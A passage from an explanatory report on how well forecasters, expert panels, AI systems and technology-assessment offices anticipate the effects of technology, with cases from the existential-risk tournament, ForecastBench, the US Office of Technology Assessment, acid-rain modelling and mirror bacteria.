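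An auditor who starts with the written predictions can check whether they were right, but will not notice an effect that those predictions left out.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems because the organisers write precise questions and plan from the start to check the answers. They work best when the answers arrive soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting threats to humanity's survival, because feedback is slow and short-term events that indicate the long-term risk are hard to find.

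Later that year, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to deal with this by combining short-range and long-range questions. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics or "superforecasters", who had the best records in earlier tournaments. They spent four months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved the other much, and suggests that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would soon prove them wrong.

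By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI:

| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
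| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

Superforecasters and specialists made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Adjusting every forecast on the assumption that experts expect too much progress would have improved these forecasts but worsened the ones that expected too little.

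Across all 38 questions, specialists answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple baselines, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. The baselines had an advantage because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters are most useful when a trend breaks, which may rarely happen within a few years.

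The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust. They found almost no relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about extinction, so the results don't yet show whether 1 or 6 percent is closer to the truth. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make such forecasts cheaply and in large numbers. The main comparison with people is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. All the questions concern future events, so a system can't find the answers in its training data.

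In 2024 superforecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions. In spring 2026 they still led on questions from prediction markets, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems had probably caught up overall by July.

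Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. The organisers adjust the scores for difficulty, but the adjustment adds uncertainty. Superforecasters quoted in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that many questions reward quick access to data more than judgement, and that frequent testing gives AI systems many chances to get lucky. For example, if 20 systems are only as good as the superforecasters, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking clearly better by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will.

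The published statistics are more consistent with a tie between AI systems and superforecasters than with a win for either. For an AI system called Cassi, *The copier line* cites a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a system no better than the superforecasters would do at least this well 41 percent of the time. The same analysis uses a tougher baseline for 527 ForecastBench entrants, the market price they could see when they answered. It finds that 442 did worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably did better. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that no test of the claims of parity has yet been rigorous enough to rule out luck or leaked answers. The risk of leaks is greater in studies that reuse old questions than on ForecastBench.

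These results all concern short periods. ForecastBench started in 2024, so none of its scored forecasts can cover much more than two years. An AI system that matches superforecasters over a few months may or may not match nuclear specialists over 25 years, and no one will be able to check for a long time. Researchers can't simply give today's systems the questions from 1997, because the systems' training data includes what happened next.

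### Three different tasks

People use the word "forecasting" for tasks that need quite different abilities.

| Task | Example | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dating a known trend | When will half of new cars be electric? | Reviews of old technology forecasts |
| Judging the chance of a named event | Will North Korea declare nuclear weapons within 25 years? | Political forecasts, tournaments, ForecastBench and most audits of impact statements |
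| Thinking of an effect that nobody has named | What else could happen if farmers give cattle this painkiller? | Almost none |

In nearly every record, forecasters answered questions that someone else had supplied. Tetlock's participants received a list of countries, and the organisers of forecasting tournaments, including one for social scientists, wrote the questions. Reviewers of old technology forecasts checked whether predictions had come true, but didn't collect important technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti call this omission a "far more profound limitation" of their study than any problem with the scoring, and note that missing a technology can be as serious as wrongly predicting one.

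The omission matters more for unintended consequences than for weapons. Researchers foresaw some of the harms in the earlier cases. Scientists expected cleaner ship fuel to warm the planet, and the polio modellers expected outbreaks after the vaccine switch, so better estimates of size and probability would have helped. But nobody asked whether diclofenac would poison India's vultures, and accurate forecasts on other questions could not have helped there.

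Past data are also less useful for forecasting unintended consequences. In a report on disruptive technologies, the National Academies point out that all forecasting methods depend on past data to some degree, but warn against relying on them alone. Forecasters can't extend a trend that no one has thought to measure yet. Average rates, such as the rate of safety actions on new drugs, help only a little, because forecasters can use them to predict that something will go wrong but not what.

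Researchers could directly test how well people forecast a technology's long-term effects. Before the technology comes into use, they could ask several groups to list its possible effects, then check the lists ten or twenty years later. They would need to measure both the share of listed harms that occurred and the share of actual harms that had been listed. If ten harms occurred and a group had listed four of them, it would have anticipated 40 percent. That figure would be too high if other harms had occurred that nobody had noticed yet.

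Some of the work could begin now, because governments have archives of old impact statements. A researcher could check whether each statement mentioned the harms that later came to light. De Leo's count of dam assessments that left out schistosomiasis is a small version of this test. But it covers one disease that specialists already linked to dams, so it measures whether assessors used existing knowledge, not whether they could have anticipated a new harm.

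## Whether mixing disciplines improves forecasts

Assessors can miss a harm that specialists in another field already know about. Many assessors of dams, for example, missed the risk of schistosomiasis. Including those specialists should help assessors think of more harms, and many researchers believe it also makes forecasts more accurate. The mathematical case for greater accuracy depends on people from different fields making different mistakes, and experiments have barely tested whether they do.

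### Why averaging helps

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, popularised a formula he calls the diversity prediction theorem. Statisticians had used equivalent ones before.

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasts − spread of the forecasts

Here, a forecast's error is its squared distance from the true value. The spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average.

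To prove it, call the true value T, one person's forecast x and the group's average m. Then:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Averaging this over everyone in the group removes the middle term, because the deviations above and below m cancel out. The average error therefore equals the spread plus (m − T)², which is the error of the average forecast. Moving the spread to the other side gives Page's formula.

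Suppose the true value is 50:

| Forecasts | Average | Average error | Spread | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 60, 75 | 55 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 70, 75, 80 | 75 | 642 | 17 | 625 |
| 30, 60, 75, 90 | 63.75 | 681 | 492 | 189 |

In the top row, the average is closer to the truth than any of the three forecasts, because two are too high and one is too low. The forecasters in the middle row share a bias that averaging can't remove. Anyone who saw only the forecasts would probably trust the middle row more than the top row, because its forecasts agree. Climate models of cleaner ship fuel may likewise have agreed because most of them shared an assumption about the size of exhaust particles.

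The bottom row adds a forecast of 90 to the first group, which increases the spread but makes the average worse. Page's formula is true of any set of forecasts, including probabilities scored with the Brier score, so it can't show that a more varied group will do better. It guarantees only that the average forecast is at least as good as a typical member's.

A more useful formula takes account of how similar people's mistakes are. If n forecasters have no overall bias, each has an expected squared error of E, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, then:

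expected error of the average = E × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose the correlation between two forecasters' errors is 0.6 if they work in the same field and 0.2 if they work in different fields. If each forecaster alone has an expected squared error of E, averaging two forecasts from different fields reduces it to 0.6 × E, the same as averaging an unlimited number from one field. An outsider can be less accurate than a colleague and still help more. If a specialist's typical error is 20, averaging with an equally accurate colleague gives an expected squared error of 320, while averaging with an outsider whose typical error is 25 gives about 306.

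These correlations are invented, however. Two economists may disagree more than an economist and an engineer who read the same newspapers.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Page made a much stronger claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, ten problem solvers picked at random from all 6,840 possible ones did better as a group than the ten that did best alone. The solvers looked for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle, and each had three different step lengths between 1 and 20. A solver with steps of 12, 4 and 13 checks the value 12 places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with 4 and 13, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value.

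*The Logic of Diversity* explains the result as a relay in which each solver starts where the previous one got stuck. The best solvers tend to resemble one another, so they get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also presented a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized as trivial in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, that all of them together never fail, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. In Thompson's example, there are six kinds of solver. Fifty solvers picked at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, and a group with all six always succeeds. But the best fifty of 10,000 random picks will all be copies of the single best solver, so they will sometimes fail. This has little to do with choosing a panel of experts, because a panel can't contain copies of the same person. Thompson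 also found that the theorem was false as stated and needed a further assumption.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but thought randomness explained it better than diversity did. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing solvers' step lengths position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible score on this measure, they did worse than the median random group.

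Thompson's objection to the theorem is convincing, but the one about randomness is weaker because it relies on Hong and Page's poor measure of diversity. That measure treats a solver with steps of 10, 6 and 17 as completely different from one with steps of 17, 10 and 6, and a group can get the top score with only ten step lengths. In the run that Thompson published, the ten best solvers used only 10 of the 20 step lengths between them, while a random group used 19. Thompson's test doesn't rule out that this greater variety of step lengths explains the random group's success.

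Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, also replicated the work. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show whether or when it does.

Even a sound version of the result would apply poorly to forecasting. The relay works because each solver can tell immediately whether a new answer is better than the old one, but forecasters who disagree about a dam's effects in 2050 can't yet check whose answer is better.

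### The social scientists' tournaments

The best-known evidence from real forecasts comes from two tournaments held during the Covid-19 pandemic and reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023). Teams forecast up to 12 monthly measures of American society, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams, including some from the first round, forecast the following six months. Every team received at least three years of past data.

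On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The models used the historical average, a straight-line trend or random changes like those in the past. The scientists clearly beat all three models on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They beat the public on four measures.

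Some teams did better than others. The Forecasting Collaborative concluded that teams were more accurate if they used past data and simpler models, had published research on the topic, or were interdisciplinary. The evidence for the last of these is much weaker than for the others. The following estimates come from one analysis of both tournaments, converted from a logarithmic scale:

| Team characteristic | Estimated difference in error | 95 percent range |
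|---|---|---|
| Had entered forecasting tournaments before | 30 percent lower | 49 to 2 percent lower |
| Had published on the topic | 23 percent lower | 35 to 8 percent lower |
| Interdisciplinary | 69 percent lower | 92 percent lower to 17 percent higher |
| Social or behavioural scientists | 68 percent lower | 91 percent lower to 13 percent higher |
| Data scientists | 59 percent lower | 89 percent lower to 53 percent higher |

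The range around the 69 percent reduction for interdisciplinary teams includes no effect. The analysis seems to compare all three kinds of team with a few that fitted none of the descriptions, which would explain why the three estimates are so large and so uncertain. It is more relevant to compare interdisciplinary teams with teams from one field. Their estimate differs from that for social scientists by about one percentage point and from that for data scientists by about ten.

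Researchers also formed their own teams and chose which measures to forecast, so the interdisciplinary teams may have been more experienced or more committed in ways that the analysis missed. The 86 teams in the first tournament had only 135 members in total, so many must have had only one. The tournaments are good evidence that expertise in social science adds little to short-term forecasts of this kind, but they barely test whether mixing disciplines improves forecasts.

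### Teams and training in the Good Judgment Project

Researchers have better evidence that working in a team helps. Between 2011 and 2015, five university groups competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. The Good Judgment Project won, and also identified the first superforecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's participants made about 199 political and economic events over two years. The project tested its methods in randomised trials, according to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*, so differences between groups are unlikely to reflect who chose to join them.

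*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, reports that probability training, teamwork and tracking improved accuracy. The training taught some participants to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Some participants worked in teams, where they shared information and argued about their reasons. The project tracked everyone's results and put the top 2 percent together in elite teams.

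*Research summary prediction polling* reports gains of about 10 percent each from training and teamwork. A 10 percent gain would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.18. A formula for combining many people's forecasts improved accuracy by 35 percent over a simple average.

The formula gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts. It also moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 100 percent, because people who know different things can together justify more confidence than each has alone. Suppose two people start at 50 percent, and each learns a fact that raises their estimate to 70 percent. If they learned the same fact, 70 percent is the right answer. If they learned independent facts, multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. A simple average gives 70 percent in both cases, which is too low when the facts are independent.

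None of these trials compared teams from several disciplines with teams from one. They show that sharing information helps. People from different fields may have more information to share, but this is a guess. The project chose the elite teams' members for ability, and those teams did extremely well, which counts against applying Hong and Page's slogan to forecasting.

### Weighting experts by performance

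In politics, forecasters can build a track record within a year or two. Specialists in rare or distant harms usually can't, so some analysts test them instead. The most widely used method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft in the Netherlands. Each expert estimates a quantity and gives a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Among the real questions, the analysts include a dozen or so test questions whose answers only they know. They give more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the answer about nine times in ten, and may give none to those who do badly enough.

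In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the method. They set the weights with 80 percent of the test questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance scored better than treating the experts equally in 26 of the 33 studies. The combined ranges were about half as vague, though they contained the answer somewhat less reliably. Cooke was judging his own method. Also, somebody already knew the answers to the test questions, so the results don't show that the weights work for effects decades away.

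Mixed panels cause a further difficulty. A hydrologist may do badly on test questions about snails and still be the best judge of whether a reservoir will stay fresh. One answer is to divide the forecast into parts and let each specialist handle the part they know:

chance of outbreak = chance the water stays fresh × chance that snails then spread × chance that the parasite then arrives

If the three specialists say 90, 80 and 70 percent, the chance of an outbreak by this route is the product of their estimates, about 50 percent. Averaging them to get 80 percent would be meaningless because each specialist is answering a different question, so Page's formula doesn't apply. Combining fields helps here because it covers every step. But the errors multiply too, so if each estimate is a tenth too high, the result is about a third too high. The calculation also leaves out any route that nobody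 thought of.

### Why fields are hard to combine

Interdisciplinary work is harder to get funded. In 2016 Lindell Bromham and colleagues studied 18,476 applications made over five years to a major Australian research programme. The more distant the fields an application combined, the less likely it was to be funded, even after the researchers allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of university. Some applications that combined distant fields may have been weaker, but reviewers may also struggle to judge work partly outside their own field.

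Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied 62 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation and found that spreading a project over several universities caused more trouble than mixing disciplines did.

Specialists also disagree about what counts as evidence. In the dispute over corn ethanol, one side relied on estimates of how farmers respond to prices and the other on a model of carbon in soil. Averaging their answers would not have settled whether the land had been under grass for 10 years or 50. Asking which measurement would change each side's mind is more useful in such cases.

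Knowledge that only one member of a group has may never come up in discussion. Psychologists have tested this with "hidden profile" experiments, in which a group can find the best answer only by combining facts that different members hold. In 2012 Li Lu and colleagues pooled 65 such studies. Groups were about eight times less likely to find the answer when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them, largely because people kept discussing what they already had in common. An interdisciplinary panel is in much the same position, since its members are included for knowledge the others lack.

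People in groups also feel pressure to agree. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as crime figures several times. Students who could see one another's answers gave increasingly similar answers, but the group's average got no more accurate. By Page's formula, if the spread in the example above fell from 350 to 100 while the average stayed at 55, the average member's error would fall from 375 to 125. The members would seem more accurate and more certain, but the group's forecast would be as wrong as before.

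The Good Judgment Project's teams did improve, perhaps because their members exchanged reasons as well as numbers. A common precaution is to collect private estimates both before and after people discuss their reasons. This resembles the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. The 1964 RAND study that did so poorly in Mullins's review used Delphi, so the method does not guarantee accuracy.

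### Longer lists and better probabilities

In *Making the Difference*, Page treats problem solving and prediction as separate tasks, and argues that in problem solving, different tools can achieve more together than separately. Listing possible harms is closer to problem solving, because someone who can't help with most of the list can still add a harm that everyone else missed.

Suppose a new chemical has ten harms, five of them chemical and five ecological. A chemist has a 60 percent chance of thinking of each chemical harm and a 5 percent chance of thinking of each ecological one, and an ecologist's chances are the reverse. If they all work independently, four chemists will find 5.8 of the ten harms on average, while two chemists and two ecologists will find 8.6. The mixed group finds slightly fewer of the chemical harms but over four times as many of the ecological ones.

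However, the ecologists may be poor judges of how likely the chemical harms are, and averaging in their estimates could make the forecast worse. Averaging can also hide a warning from the one member who knows about a harm. Suppose one member of a panel of ten has good reason to think a harm is 90 percent likely, and the other nine, who know nothing about it, say 5 percent. The average is 13.5 percent, so the panel dismisses a harm that one of its members had identified. In India, a vet, a drug regulator and a pharmacist might all have given a low chance that a cattle painkiller would lead to rotting carcasses, and their estimates would have outweighed that of somebody who had watched vultures feed.

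It therefore makes sense to have people from many fields list possible consequences, each working alone at first, and to be more selective about who estimates the probabilities. The organiser can give more weight to people who know the mechanism or have done well on test questions, and can ask anyone with an unusually high estimate to explain it before averaging the estimates. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately, but apparently none have applied all of it to a technology and then recorded that technology's later effects.

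## What assessment offices and international panels have achieved

Governments have tried parts of this procedure for decades. Some employ permanent staff to collect knowledge from many fields and report on a technology's possible effects, and others appoint international panels. Few of these bodies have checked their own forecasts. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, closed in 1995, long enough ago that others can now compare its forecasts with what happened.

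### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the 1960s, Congress had few scientific advisers of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Congress founded OTA in 1972 to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

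A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from the chairman of a congressional committee and its senior member from the other party. OTA's director submitted proposals to a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the board decided which to pursue. OTA's *The Assessment Process* puts the staff at about 200, two-thirds of them researchers. OTA hired about 40 percent of the researchers temporarily, for particular studies.

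For each major study, OTA set up an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA wanted a wide range of views and didn't ask the panel to agree, which avoided some of the pressure that makes experts' opinions converge. The staff remained responsible for the conclusions. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board authorised its release. Most full studies took one to two years. They set out policy options without recommending any.

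### A warning about ethanol

In 1980, a quarter-century before the American ethanol mandate, OTA studied how much energy the country could get from crops, wood and waste. One chapter of its report, *Issues and Findings*, examines a popular claim that fuel ethanol would not compete with food, because distilleries can sell their leftover grain as animal feed.

OTA found that the leftovers from making corn ethanol replace soybean meal, not corn. Farmers could therefore grow fewer soybeans, but the corn would take at least 30 to 40 percent more land than soybeans supplying the same protein as the leftovers. To make up the difference, farmers would have to plough poorer land, which would tend to erode more easily, and they would do so only if crop prices rose.

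| What OTA expected in 1980 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Crop prices could begin to rise significantly at about 2 billion gallons of ethanol a year | Production passed 2 billion gallons in 2002, when corn still cost less than the $2.50 a bushel that OTA had assumed in 1980 |
| Large-scale production would require millions of acres of new cropland, much of it prone to erosion | The mandate added about 5.2 million acres by 2016 and increased soil erosion by 4.7 percent, by the estimate of Lark and colleagues |
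| Wood would probably supply at least 4 quads of energy a year by 2000 | Wood supplied about 2.3 quads |

*A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, about 1 percent of American energy use in 2000.*

OTA was right about how the harm would arise but put the threshold for higher prices too low, partly because farmers learned to grow more corn on each acre. It had called its calculation conservative and warned that future yields were unknown. Much larger volumes of ethanol did raise corn prices, and Lark and colleagues estimate the increase at 5.6 percent for each extra billion gallons a year. They also found that ploughing new land caused nearly three times as much extra erosion as planting more corn on existing fields, which supports OTA's concern about poorer land.

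The chapter covers environmental damage from erosion, water pollution and changes to forests, but not from the carbon that ploughed soil releases. The dispute between Lark and colleagues and the USDA later centred on this carbon. OTA missed what may be ethanol's most important side effect, though few people in 1980 were judging fuels by their greenhouse gases.

A rival forecast did no better on the size of the industry. In May 1980 the Energy Research Advisory Board (1980), which advised the Department of Energy, expected production to reach 200 to 300 million gallons a year by 1985. OTA thought 1 to 3 billion was possible if the industry grew as fast as it could. Actual production was about 600 million.

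In 2007 Congress required up to 15 billion gallons of corn ethanol a year, over seven times the level at which OTA had expected trouble. OTA had been closed for 12 years, and nobody had the job of updating its study with new yields and prices. Congress might have ignored an update too, since it also wanted to support farmers and import less oil.

One study is not enough to judge the overall accuracy of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), especially a study that is interesting mainly because ethanol later became controversial. OTA produced about 750 reports and papers, and apparently nobody has systematically scored their forecasts. Five OTA staff members once reviewed 18 of its reports, but they concentrated on the quality of the policy analysis.

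### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government. The next year they stopped funding OTA, which cost about $21 million a year. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but said that other agencies did the same work.

Critics also called OTA slow and biased. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, recalled that its reports too often arrived after Congress had decided. The accusation of bias came mainly from supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, because OTA doubted that the shield would work. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan but praised OTA's quality controls. The government ended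 the programme in 1993 without building the shield.

The complaint about speed was fair, since members of Congress can't always wait 18 months for advice. But when a harm takes 20 years to appear, an 18-month study can be finished in time if it is requested early enough. The claim of duplication looks weaker given what followed. Congress had suggested that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, could take over any necessary work. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002, seven years after the vote, and had published only 16 by April 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service.

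Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, that OTA failed to identify effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, or when one technology sets off a chain of further changes. This weakness may have come partly from the way OTA chose its studies, since a committee usually asks about one technology at a time.

In 2019 GAO set up a larger science and technology team, with plans to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140. The same year, the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed Congress's scientific advice and found that no agency expressly took responsibility for reports on possible future issues. It also found that the number of committee staff had fallen by 38 percent since 1981, leaving fewer people to read the advisers' reports. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the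 agency by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

### Parliamentary offices in Europe

Several European parliaments set up offices modeled on OTA and kept them after OTA closed. Since 1990 the offices have cooperated through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network. They differ mainly in who does the assessments.

| Country | Who does the work | History |
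|---|---|---|
| France | Members of parliament, who write the reports themselves | Since 1983 |
| Denmark | Staff who organise panels of ordinary citizens as well as experts | Since 1986, but without its state grant since 2012 |
| United Kingdom | Parliamentary staff, who write short briefings | Since 1989, permanent since 2001 |
| Germany | A research institute in Karlsruhe, under contract | Since 1990 |
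| Spain | Staff who interview scientists and summarise the evidence | Since 2021 |

In Denmark's "consensus conferences", a panel of about 15 citizens studied a subject, questioned experts in public and wrote its own conclusions. Other countries copied the method. But small advisory bodies are easy to cut, because few voters notice when they are gone. The office that ran the conferences lost its funding from the Danish parliament and survives as a private foundation, and the Flemish parliament in Belgium closed its own assessment office in 2012.

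The accuracy of these offices is as poorly documented as OTA's, but one German study from around 2010 can be compared with a real event. It warned that in a power cut lasting weeks, telephones, card payments, trains and fuel pumps would start to fail within hours or days. When mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day in April 2025, trains stopped, card payments failed and mobile networks went down as their batteries ran out. The study's more alarming warnings, about food supplies and hospitals, concern a much longer failure that nobody in Europe has experienced.

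### The methods they use

Andrews describes a range of methods for anticipating unintended consequences, which assessment bodies can combine.

| Method | What people do | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Compare the technology with something familiar | Testing a drug on mice to predict its effects on people | Nobody knows beforehand where the likeness ends |
| Interpolation | Work out how people's habits and skills will change when a new tool replaces an old one | A hospital's computerised ordering system, meant to reduce errors, after which more patients died | It needs detailed observation of everyday work |
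| Projection | Calculate effects from what is known about a physical or social system | Estimating how robots affect jobs and wages | It takes a lot of work and leaves out whatever isn't in the model |
| Organised discussion | Have people with different knowledge question one another | Public deliberation about New Jersey's energy future | It takes time, and people may misunderstand one another |

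Andrews then asks whether such methods could have helped with chlorofluorocarbons, drones, Facebook's Newsfeed and thalidomide, a sedative sold from 1957 that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Thalidomide's makers relied on an analogy with laboratory animals, which had shown no such harm. Researchers later found that the drug does cause malformations in rabbits, so the analogy might have revealed the danger if the makers had chosen a better animal.

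In the United States, a chemist, a pharmacologist and a medical officer reviewed the application to sell thalidomide. None of them was satisfied with the evidence, and they delayed approval until the company withdrew its application. The company had to show that the drug was safe, so the reviewers didn't need to predict the birth defects. OTA and the European offices have never had the power to hold back a product until its maker shows that it is safe.

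Andrews concludes that projection was useful in all four cases but rarely in time, and that discussion and other procedures may work somewhat better than analysis. The evidence is thin, and Andrews calls the findings suggestive. All four technologies had already caused trouble, so the comparison can't show which methods prevent it. The classification is also uncertain, because Andrews writes in the summary that projection had some value in every case but elsewhere describes it as having failed with thalidomide.

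Testing did not help anticipate harm in any of the four cases, apparently because the companies tested whether their products worked but not what other effects the products might have. This is a reason to change what companies test for rather than to stop testing.

### The acid-rain model

Projection has been more successful where scientists already understood the harm and governments needed to agree on what to do. In 1972 scientific organisations from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna so that scientists from both sides of the Cold War could work on shared problems. Acid rain was one such problem, because sulphur from coal smoke crosses borders and makes rain acidic, which damages lakes, soils and forests.

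In 1985 many European countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent each. This was simple but inefficient, because a tonne of sulphur does more harm in some places than in others. By then a team at the institute, whose leaders included Leen Hordijk and Joseph Alcamo, was building a computer model called RAINS to find better targets. It links three calculations:

1. From each country's fuel use and pollution controls, the model estimates its emissions and the cost of reducing them.
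2. From weather records, it estimates how much of each country's sulphur lands in each part of Europe.
3. It compares the sulphur landing in each place with the "critical load", the most that the local ecosystem can take over the long term without damage.

The central equation adds up the contributions of all countries:

sulphur landing in a place = sum of (each country's emissions × share that lands there) + background

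The team could also run the calculation in reverse, by choosing a limit for each place and finding the cheapest cuts that would meet those limits. Suppose two countries each emit 100 units of sulphur, and a forest receives 20 percent of country A's emissions and 5 percent of country B's. The forest gets 25 units, but its critical load is 10. To close 60 percent of that gap, the amount has to fall by 9 units, to 16. If both countries cut by the same percentage, each must cut 36 percent, for a total of 72 units. If only A cuts, 45 units are enough. Having A make the whole cut is the cheaper option overall unless each unit costs more than four times as much to cut in A as in B.

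Negotiators used this approach for a new treaty, signed in Oslo in 1994, which set different targets for different countries. They all started from a RAINS scenario that would close 60 percent of the gap between actual sulphur levels and critical loads, but several countries promised smaller cuts than it required.

Governments trusted the model partly because they supplied and checked their own data, and because the institute belonged to neither side. The team also met negotiators regularly and built the model to run on an ordinary personal computer. It combined economics, meteorology and ecology in one calculation. The institute was never entirely safe politically, and in 1982 the Reagan administration stopped paying the American subscription, which a private academy had to take over.

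The Swedish scientist Svante Odén had drawn attention to acid rain in the late 1960s, about 15 years before work on the RAINS model began. The case is therefore good evidence that an international institute can help governments respond to a known harm, but not that it can detect a new one.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one of the two. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The group thought somebody might be able to build a whole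 mirror bacterium within a few decades.

The danger comes from the same property that makes mirror drugs attractive. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and use enzymes that fit those shapes, so they might not detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. It couldn't digest many ordinary nutrients, but it could live on some that have no handedness, such as glycerol. If it escaped, it might infect people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies.

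Synthetic biologists could judge whether anyone could build a mirror cell, but they needed immunologists to say whether the body could fight it and ecologists to say whether it could survive outdoors. The group included all these specialists, along with plant scientists and experts on biological weapons. The Asilomar meeting of 1975, by contrast, had too little expertise in infectious disease. Some of the group's members, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

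The group published a technical report of about 300 pages, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they were safe, and asked funders not to support the work. In February 2025, participants at a meeting to mark 50 years since the Asilomar conference issued a statement of support. At further meetings that year in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, scientists discussed where research should stop. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms.

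The main disagreement is about the steps that come before a complete mirror cell. The chemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes in China, argued in 2025 that mirror life is still distant and that broad restrictions could block useful research on mirror molecules. Others would stop earlier, for instance before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because having one would make the remaining steps much easier.

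Nobody can test the warning about mirror bacteria directly without making one, but researchers can test parts of it safely. In 1993 a group injected mice with a small protein and with its mirror image, and only the ordinary version provoked antibodies. That supports one step in the argument but doesn't show that a whole mirror bacterium could grow in an animal. No company or university depends on mirror bacteria yet, so there is a rare chance to act before they become hard to give up. Holding off on making them would sacrifice little if mirror molecules remain available for medicine.

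### Two new UN panels

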